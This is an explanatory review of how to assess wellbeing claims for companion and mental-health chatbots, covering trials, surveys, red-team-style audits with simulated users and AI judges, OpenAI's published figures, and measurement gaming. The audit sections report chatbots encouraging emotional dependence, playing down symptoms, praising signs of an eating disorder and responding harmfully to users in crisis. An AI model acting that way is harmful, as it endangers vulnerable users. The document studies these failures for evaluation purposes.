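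Comparing an app's users with people on a waiting list is a fair test of whether the app is better than waiting. This accounts for natural recovery, but not for any improvement that comes from attention or from expecting to feel better. Cachia and colleagues used a waiting list and acknowledge that they can't rule out these effects. A company that claims that conversations with its AI cause the improvement needs a stricter comparison, such as with another activity or a sham version of the app without the part that is supposed to work.

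A trial that only compares versions of a product can show which version is best for wellbeing, but not whether any of them is better than not using the product. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes one that compared ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that didn't use the chatbot.

When researchers take a product away, participants choose what replaces it, and the study compares the product with that replacement. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with other apps. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services, which stopped people from switching to another chatbot. Their result therefore applies to AI assistants in general, not to OpenAI's in particular.

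### Blinding, dropout, novelty and other people

People given a companion chatbot know they have it, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't tell the drug from a dummy pill. The chatbot users may therefore report feeling better because they expect to or want to please the researchers. Tong and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 85% of the trials they reviewed, mostly because of a lack of blinding. One partial remedy is to have the control group give up the product briefly, as in the ChatGPT and Facebook experiments, so that everyone feels they are taking part in the same kind of study. Companies can do better when they compare two versions of a product, because users needn't know which one they have.

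Dropout can undo the benefit of randomising. Suppose 80 of 100 users finish a trial and improve by 0.3 on average, while the 20 who leave get worse by 0.5. The true average improvement is 0.14, less than half the finishers' average. Dropout is particularly worrying when it differs between groups. In the ChatGPT experiment, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74.3% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the longer abstainers stood to earn $80 instead of $5.71. The study would understate the benefit of quitting if the loneliest people in the one-day group left, and overstate it if the least lonely did. An auditor can recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people and check whether the improvement remains.

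Most of these trials last only weeks, while the app is still new to participants. Early enthusiasm can fade, and some harms may take longer to develop. The widower might enjoy the first six weeks of conversation and lose touch with his friends only in the second year.

His friends may be lonelier too, but a trial that surveys only users would miss that. If the friends were in the control group, their loneliness would lower that group's scores and make the chatbot look better. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole dormitories or towns, but they then need more participants because people who live together tend to have similar scores.

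### Rare severe harm

Suppose an app raises wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations for 999 users in 1,000 but sends the other one into a crisis that lowers it by 3. The average gain is still about 0.197, so researchers have to count such crises to detect the harm.

A trial that finds no cases of a harm can't rule out that the harm occurs rarely. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n when no cases are found. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a trial of 2,000 people finds no cases, the bound is about 1 in 667, so the trial can't exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. Excluding that rate takes about 3,000 people without a case, and excluding a rate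 of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

Even these bounds hold only if the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many people and for how long. A trial that relies on a mood questionnaire after six weeks could miss a participant who became delusional and stopped answering. The bounds also apply only to people like the participants, so a trial that excluded suicidal volunteers can't show that the app is safe for them.

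If a participant has a crisis, the researchers have to work out whether the product caused it, since people also have crises without chatbots. They would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000.

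## What have studies of chatbot users found?

Studies of chatbots seem to contradict each other. In some, users became happier or less lonely, and in others nothing changed or users became lonelier. The results differ partly because researchers compared chatbots with different things, from ordinary life to texting a stranger, and partly because they waited different lengths of time before asking people how they felt.

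### Compared with a waiting list or ordinary life

The most favourable result is for Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built and tested themselves. In their 2025 trial, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell in both groups, but by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more in the Therabot group. A waiting list is an easy comparator, because even people who got a pamphlet or website improved by 0.3 standard deviations more than people who waited, according to the review by Tong and colleagues. Subtracting that 0.3 would still leave Therabot with a benefit of at least 0.5.

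In the Flourish trial, Cachia and colleagues tested a milder claim on healthier people, 486 students at three American institutions. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their sense of belonging also grew, and their loneliness fell a little faster. The trial found no significant effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

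Each of the positive results is weak evidence by itself. Cachia and colleagues tested 12 main outcomes, and the groups diverged enough on six of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. The p-values (the chance of a gap at least that large if the app did nothing) ran from 0.020 to 0.047. A strict correction for testing 12 outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the six meets it. But a useless app would produce fewer than one false positive in 12 tests on average, so six results in the app's favour are probably not all luck. They aren't independent, though, because people who feel good tend to score well on several scales at once.

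Two of the six authors work for Flourish Science and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it. The three authors without a stake led recruitment and data collection on the campuses.

A much larger trial, also with a control group that carried on as usual, had the opposite result for loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked about half of 12,365 French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that these participants enjoyed the conversations but ended the trial lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations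 may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) is by three economists at French research institutions, who planned their analysis in advance. With about 6,000 people per group, a trial can detect a difference of around 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise in loneliness could be real but too small for most participants to notice. Participants talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, and the experiment by Shi and colleagues on choosing AI support suggests that people who wouldn't otherwise confide in a chatbot may get less out of it than willing users do.

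Zhao and colleagues reached a matching conclusion by removing AI instead of adding it. They paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and those users became less lonely and saw more of other people than users who stopped for one day. Together, these two experiments by separate teams are fairly strong evidence. But participants in both knew whether they were using AI, and if most of them believed that chatbots isolate people, that belief could have biased their answers. The extra meals eaten alone are harder to explain this way, because people can report a meal more definitely than a feeling.

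### Compared with another activity or another person

Guingrich and Graziano, both at Princeton, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika or word games, a stricter test than comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list. They found no significant overall effect on social health, relationships or loneliness, though the trial was small.

Participants with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers scored impact by how far each answer was from neutral, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped a friendship would get the same score as someone who said it had badly harmed one.

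In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026), and texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

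If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students, so the trial could easily have missed a difference between Sam and the journal of less than 0.4 standard deviations. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly face to face, and that it's unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. De Freitas is the adviser who owns shares in Flourish, but both objections are reasonable. A fellow student you have met might become a friend or introduce you to others, and that could matter more than anything in the texts.

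De Freitas had earlier found a better result for chatbots over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which Harvard Business School partly funded, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. People who used the companion daily for a week kept getting this relief, but it didn't build up from one session to the next.

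### Compared with other chatbot conversations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested whether a chatbot's personal advice helps people. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who received personal advice said they had followed it. More than 60% said they had followed it even when the stakes were high.

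Following the personal advice left people no happier than the hobby group. Straight after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower on a combined wellbeing scale. By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scales of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a lasting advantage of more than 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely. This null result is therefore much more informative than the Replika trial's. But both groups talked to GPT-4o, so this design can't detect benefits or harms common to any conversation with it.

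People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, a result that a company might want to advertise. But the same was true in the hobby group, where following the advice could mean something as minor as trying a new recipe, so the advice itself may not explain the difference. People who act on suggestions may already be motivated to change their lives, or they may report improvement to please the researchers.

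Luettgau and colleagues also screened out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so they tested a safer product than the one OpenAI offered the public. Two of the ten authors list an affiliation with Limbic AI, which makes mental health software.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also compared chatbot users with each other, in a trial published in 2025 with OpenAI employees among the authors. About 980 people used text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with different instructions about what to discuss. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so the loneliness could have come first. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial also had no control group, so it can't show whether ChatGPT users were better or worse off than they would have been without it.

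### Following users without a trial

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, so evidence about a year of use comes from surveys.

In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, users who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, but users who made the chatbot a bigger part of their daily lives had higher wellbeing. Both the company and its critics could therefore cite the survey. It's also hard to identify the companionship users. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform, so a company that asked only that question could accurately report that few users came mainly for companionship. Yet 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion", and about 93% of the 237 people who donated their chat histories had at least one companionable conversation.

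Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily engaged with their chatbots, or still confided in them, tended to have lower wellbeing and to spend less time with other people in person. Differences in time spent with people statistically explained most of the link between this chatbot use and lower wellbeing.

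These effects are tiny. A user one standard deviation above average in first-year use would have wellbeing about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use. A bigger problem is that the researchers measured both time spent with other people and final wellbeing in the second survey, so the order of events is unclear. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people may have lost friends, felt worse and turned to chatbots.

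Researchers can better establish what came first by surveying people more times. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased became lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, that effect was not significant, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Whether this study counts against chatbots therefore depends on which measure is used. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls the study exploratory, which seems right.

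The study from Ash's makers reported the most favorable results for users but had the weakest design. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks, with no control group. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. Sleep quality and satisfaction with relationships also improved, and people left home slightly more often. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

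Tong and colleagues' control groups improved by 0.36 in eight weeks. The comparison with Ash's users is loose because the control groups were in depression trials and answered different questions, but Ash's users could plausibly have improved this much without Ash. They also took the "baseline" survey after their first session, up to a week after signing up, so nobody knows how they felt before they started.

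The sample is also unusual because it includes only people who answered both surveys. Their median time in the app was about 2,340 minutes over 28 days, or 84 minutes a day. The app may have been open but idle for some of that time, but these are probably some of Ash's keenest users. The sample would exclude people who tried the app, felt worse and deleted it.

To their credit, Van Swearingen and colleagues checked for a harm, an inflated belief in one's own special abilities, and found no change. Three of the four authors list Slingshot AI as an affiliation, and the data came from the company's app.

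### Effects by comparator and length

| Comparator | Study | Length | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Therabot trial | 4 weeks | Depression symptoms fell by 0.8–0.9 SD more |
| Waiting list | Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Positive emotion 0.33 SD higher; no significant effect on depression or stress |
| Life as usual | Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
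| Two weeks without AI | Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Lonelier, less social contact |
| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | No significant effect on loneliness |
| One-sentence journal | Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Texting a fellow student | Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell only with the student |
| Talking to a stranger | De Freitas and colleagues | One conversation | Similar relief from loneliness |
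| Hobby talk with the same chatbot | Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | Wellbeing 0.09 lower at once, 0.02 lower after 2–3 weeks |
| Other versions of ChatGPT | OpenAI and MIT Media Lab | 4 weeks | Heavier users lonelier (amount of use not random) |
| Users' own first survey | Van Swearingen and colleagues | 4 weeks | Gains of 0.14–0.26 SD |
| Same people over time | Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Lonelier on one measure, no significant effect on another |
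| Less engaged users | Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Slightly lower wellbeing |

SD means standard deviation.

The clearest benefits come from studies that compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list or had no comparison group. Using a chatbot relieved loneliness in the moment better than watching YouTube did, but over two or three weeks it did no better than playing word games or keeping a journal. Study length alone can't explain the mixed results, because four-week studies have found both benefits and harms.

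### Do short-term relief and longer-term loss conflict?

Both can be true of the same person. Suppose the lonely widower feels one point less lonely for an hour after each nightly chat, but he has also stopped going to a weekly dinner with his friends, which makes him 0.2 points lonelier all the time. (The numbers are invented.) He is awake for 112 hours a week, so the chats reduce his weekly loneliness by 7 point-hours and missing the dinner increases it by about 22. Researchers will record an improvement if they question him right after a chat, but a decline if they ask about his month.

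This explanation fits much of the evidence. The participants in France enjoyed their conversations but were lonelier at the end of the month, and De Freitas and colleagues found relief that did not build up. An auditor could test the explanation with experience sampling, which would record how users feel in the hour after a chat and during the other 15 waking hours.

The Flourish trial and the French trial had conflicting results on loneliness, even though they lasted for similar periods and the control group in both carried on with ordinary life. Loneliness fell faster among people who used Flourish, but it rose among French participants who used AI tools of their choice.

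The most likely reason is that the products differ. Flourish recommends activities such as giving someone a compliment, and students typically used it for 5 to 20 minutes a week. The French researchers asked participants to have a personal conversation every day with whatever tool they chose, and nothing suggests that those tools encouraged them to see a friend. The participants differed too, since American students in autumn are already making friends and may need only a little encouragement. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of chatbot on the same people. If it's correct, a company can't use evidence from another company's chatbot to support a claim about its own, even if the claims have the same wording.

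### Which marketing claims would the studies support?

| Product | Wording the study would support | Wording it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | "Eased depression more than waiting did in adults with clinical symptoms" | "Works as well as a therapist" |
| Flourish | "Students with the app felt more positive emotion after six weeks than students without it" | "Reduces stress" |
| Replika | "A three-week trial found no significant effect on loneliness" | "Makes people more social" |
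| ChatGPT, with GPT-4o | "Three in four people said they followed its personal advice" | "Its advice makes people happier" |
| Character.AI | "More intensive users reported higher wellbeing, though companionship users reported lower" | "Companionship on Character.AI improves wellbeing" |
| Ash | "People who answered both surveys reported better sleep after four weeks" | "Ash improves sleep" |

The wording on the left is accurate, but hardly anyone would put it on a billboard.

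Flourish comes closest to having evidence for what it advertises. On the App Store, the company claims benefits for positive emotions, resilience and stress. The six-week trial supports the claim about positive emotions. It gives weak support for resilience (p = 0.047) and none for stress, so the company would need another study before an auditor could approve the stress claim.

Replika's chief executive says people become more social and more confident. Guingrich and Graziano directly tested the social claim and found no significant overall change. Their trial doesn't refute the claim, because it was small and its participants were paid recruits, who may differ from people who seek out Replika.

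The UK trial's ChatGPT results concern one conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could reasonably object that this is poor evidence about years of use or newer models. The same objection would apply if OpenAI cited an old trial in favour of its current product.

Slingshot AI says in its listing that regular Ash users gain about one more meaningful relationship on average. Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how satisfied they were with their relationships but didn't count them, so their study can't confirm this. They also didn't ask whether users "made progress or met goals", the subject of the listing's 91% figure. An auditor would have to request whatever study those numbers came from.

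People with a financial stake in the product wrote both the Flourish and the Ash papers, and both papers report benefits. These studies also had some of the most lenient comparators, so an independent team using a waiting list or no control group might have found the same benefits. The Flourish result would be much more convincing if researchers with no shares in the company repeated the trial with word games or journaling as the comparison. They wouldn't need the company's data, because they could recruit and survey students themselves. The French team didn't need a company's cooperation either, because participants chose their own AI tools, and Character.AI users provided their own chat histories. But only Slingshot AI could say how the people who left Ash before the second survey were doing when they stopped.

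## Can tests of a chatbot's answers stand in for evidence about its users?

A trial of a chatbot takes weeks and hundreds of volunteers, but anyone with an account can test its answers in an afternoon, without the company's permission or data, by sending it messages and grading the replies. These tests suit claims about how the chatbot behaves, but they are evidence for claims about its effect on users only if better answers make users better off.

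### Scripts, simulated users and graders

The simplest method is to send every chatbot the same messages, as Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) did with 17 chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots suggested outside help in all 2,550 conversations, nearly always in the first reply, but varied widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the suggestion after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept making it through all ten. A test that ended at the first reply would have scored all 17 the same.

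A script can't react to what the chatbot says, so some testers have a second AI model play the user for 10 or 20 turns. But simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the results more favourably. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are. Both studies used practical tasks, though, and a simulated user told to provoke bad answers could easily make a chatbot look worse than it is.

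Clinicians are the obvious choice to grade the answers, but they often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers using the same scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they had different priorities, such as safety or keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores would hide these differences, and an auditor who hires only one psychiatrist is partly measuring that psychiatrist's outlook.

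An AI judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply and consistently, but it can also make the same mistake repeatedly, so testers need to compare its grades with people's.

### One audit, step by step

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used AI to play the users and to act as the judge. They started with 30 imaginary users, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan, or relying on the chatbot emotionally.

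Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all 30 users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe answer. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, and the median length was eight exchanges. Another Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 scales related to mental health, including encouraging dependence and playing down symptoms.

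To check the judge, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score the same conversations. Its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.91, so the results hardly depend on which model is the judge, but both could make the same mistakes. The researchers also had 27 doctors rate 375 of the exchanges. The correlation between a doctor and the AI judge was 0.49, and between two doctors it was 0.41.

The correlation of 0.49 is low partly because the doctors disagreed with one another. Dividing it by the square root of the doctors' agreement (0.49 / √0.41) gives about 0.77, a rough estimate of how well the judge would match the average of very many doctors. That is decent, but only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did, at 0.73, but had helped design the audit.

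The chatbots did worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and their answers tended to get worse as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, which is almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's score, but the two aren't strictly comparable because GPT-5 was scored in the Claude version of the test.

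None of the nine models is current. The scores also can't show how often ordinary users get bad answers, because the simulated users were trying to get bad answers. The researcher who supervised the project works for Microsoft, which paid for the doctors' ratings and makes Copilot, a rival chatbot that wasn't in the test.

### Testing the product people actually use

Nepal et al. and Weilnhammer et al. both accessed the chatbots through APIs, the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. This can bypass the consumer product's instructions, memory and safety filters, so a company could reasonably object that the researchers hadn't tested the product it sells.

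Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, avoided this problem by using the public versions. Most of the researchers work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. They simulated six people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, at two stages of a crisis: suicidal thoughts and an explicit suicide plan. An AI judge then looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour in 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

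| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

The reported failure rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one harmful instance in 47% of conversations, so a tester could accurately report a failure rate of either 10% or 47%. Recognising a crisis also did not guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still did badly. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its chatbot recognises distress even if the chatbot responds to that distress harmfully.

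The grading is less well supported than in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, because the six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the judge's scores. Grading errors probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between Replika and Claude Sonnet 5, but they might explain the smaller gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Human testers can also check what happens outside the chat. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 in more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps to test the makers' claims of clinical expertise, evidence-based methods and safety procedures. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts.

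Wysa, an app with 6 million users, praised a tester's weight loss after the tester described several signs of an eating disorder. It also let testers leave its crisis procedure by choosing "You misunderstood". Sonar, which schools provide to students, did much better. When testers simulated a crisis, its staff phoned the child's emergency contact within 15 minutes. Another school app, Alongside, also alerted adults in simulated crises, but it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

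Two of the five apps disappeared from app stores during the project or shortly afterwards. Common Sense Media discloses that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, and says these funders don't influence its tests or scores. It also says the assessment doesn't cover long-term outcomes.

### OpenAI's figures

Unlike these testers, OpenAI can see its users' conversations. After updating the default version of GPT-5, it published some results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

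| Topic | Users showing signs in a given week | Cut in undesired answers, real conversations | Cut in undesired answers, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable answers in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These shares are small, but with 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people.

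OpenAI led with the cut of 65–80%. The clinicians' lower figures don't refute it, because the two comparisons had different starting points. OpenAI compared the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in real conversations, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on difficult cases. OpenAI also didn't publish the starting rate in real conversations, so a 65% cut could mean that undesired answers fell from 10% to 3.5% of the total, or from 1% to 0.35%.

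The improvement in the automated tests is probably exaggerated. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model will tend to do better on such cases even if it is no better overall, because of regression to the mean. Scores on two older self-harm tests rose much less, from 0.87 to 0.93 and from 0.81 to 0.89, though that may be because OpenAI worked harder on the newer topics.

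The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of answers, which OpenAI calls "fair" agreement. How good that is depends on how many answers they considered undesirable, because that determines how often they would agree by chance. If they considered half undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74%, the midpoint of the range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and 74% would be hardly any better.

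An outsider could write similar test cases, recruit clinicians, and compare the new model with an old one while OpenAI still offers both. To repeat OpenAI's own tests, the outsider would need the company's internal test cases and scoring guides.

An auditor cannot check the shares of users or the cut in real conversations without internal data. The auditor would need a sample of conversations, including ones that OpenAI's system did not flag, because small detection errors matter when a condition is rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,700 people, more than twice the true number.

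### When a better score comes with a worse outcome

A surrogate is something easy to measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. In the 1980s, many doctors treated extra heartbeats as a surrogate for survival after a heart attack. They gave survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because survivors who had many of them were more likely to die.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The researchers selected patients whose extra heartbeats, the surrogate, had already decreased on the drugs, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) as on placebo (26 of 743).

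Extra heartbeats predicted death, but that wasn't enough to make them a good surrogate. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they got shouldn't improve our prediction of their outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this condition because the heart drugs also harmed patients in ways the heartbeat count didn't capture.

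Suppose two companion chatbots give identical answers, but one also messages its users every evening at about the time they used to phone their friends. Both would get the same score on a test of their answers, but their users could end up with quite different lives.

Good answers may also fail to help the people who ask for them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three AI models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. When participants described the scenarios instead, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, often because people left out important details. The participants then named a relevant condition in fewer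 than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than among people who had looked for information in their usual ways.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users. The simulated users did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted how the real people did. The models tested are old and the study wasn't about emotional support, but a lonely or distressed person might be just as likely to leave out something important or ignore good advice.

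A tester can measure how a chatbot behaves accurately without knowing which behaviour should score higher. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues scripted, the Claude models rarely repeated the suggestion to seek outside help, but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the suggestion, but hardly ever asked about safety once the subject had changed. The researchers say nobody has yet tested which kind of response does most to get people to seek help.

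The research that Common Sense Media cites also shows that an app's rating can differ from its users' outcomes. Common Sense Media rated Alongside low-risk, but a study of students who used the app found no significant drop in overall distress after three months and mostly no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness. It rated Wysa's risk unacceptable, but in a trial with 68 chronically ill people, depression and anxiety fell among Wysa's users and not in the control group. An app can be dangerous for a teenager in crisis and still help an adult with mild symptoms, so the ratings and results don't contradict each other. But someone who knew only the ratings would probably have guessed these results wrong.

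### What study would link answers to wellbeing?

Researchers could build several versions of a chatbot that get different scores in an audit, randomly assign people to use them for a few months, and measure mood, loneliness and time with friends. If people consistently did better with the higher-scoring versions, the audit score would be a plausible substitute for measuring wellbeing directly, for that kind of product and user. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two versions would take about 1,570 people per version, or nearly 6,300 for four versions.

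None of the audits by Weilnhammer, Liao or Nepal and their colleagues followed real users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer. The researchers randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, using five levels, and measured loneliness, social connection and, with the WHO-5, wellbeing. Some participants talked to the chatbot daily for four weeks. This design can show how one trait of a chatbot affects people, but connecting an overall audit score to wellbeing would take a further study.

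Van Swearingen and colleagues studied whether changes in the wellbeing of real Ash users were related to how much they engaged with the app. To link the quality of Ash's answers to users' wellbeing, they would also have to grade the answers, and even then they couldn't rule out that people who were already improving had better conversations.

An outside team could run the full experiment without a company's help by building the versions on a model with publicly available weights. A company could run it faster with its own users. Either way, the result might not hold for a different product or for younger users.

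### Which claims can these tests confirm?

An auditor can use these tests to confirm a specific claim about behaviour under stated conditions. For example, the claim might be that a chatbot names a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, that it says it is an AI when asked, that staff phone a guardian within 15 minutes of an alert, or that a new version gives fewer harmful answers than the last one on a given set of cases. The auditor should state the version, date, language and conversation length, and whether the test used the consumer product.

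The number of conversations limits how strong the claim can be. Nepal and colleagues ran 150 conversations with each chatbot, and the chatbots suggested seeking help in every one. By the rule of three, the true failure rate for any one chatbot could be as high as 2%. It could be higher, because the 150 conversations used only 15 different openings, and real people will phrase things in ways the researchers didn't think of. Disproving a claim is much easier, since one transcript can refute "never encourages dangerous behaviour".

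The auditor could also check whether ChatGPT is "guiding—not deciding," as OpenAI puts it, by sending it a few hundred invented messages about relationships. That would show how ChatGPT answers those messages, but not how often it makes decisions for real users.

Whether a chatbot improves wellbeing also depends on what users do when they aren't reading its answers. OpenAI gives an example of how ChatGPT should reply to someone who prefers talking to AI: "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." A tester checking for emotional reliance would presumably give this reply a top score. But a lonely widower could read it every evening, agree with it, and still skip dinner with his friends to keep chatting.

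## Which measurements can a company game?

A company that advertises a wellbeing figure usually collects the figure itself and wants it to look good. Gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Some companies do this on purpose, but a company can also do it by accident when it uses the score to decide what to build.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The money supply had a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity until policymakers made it a target. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

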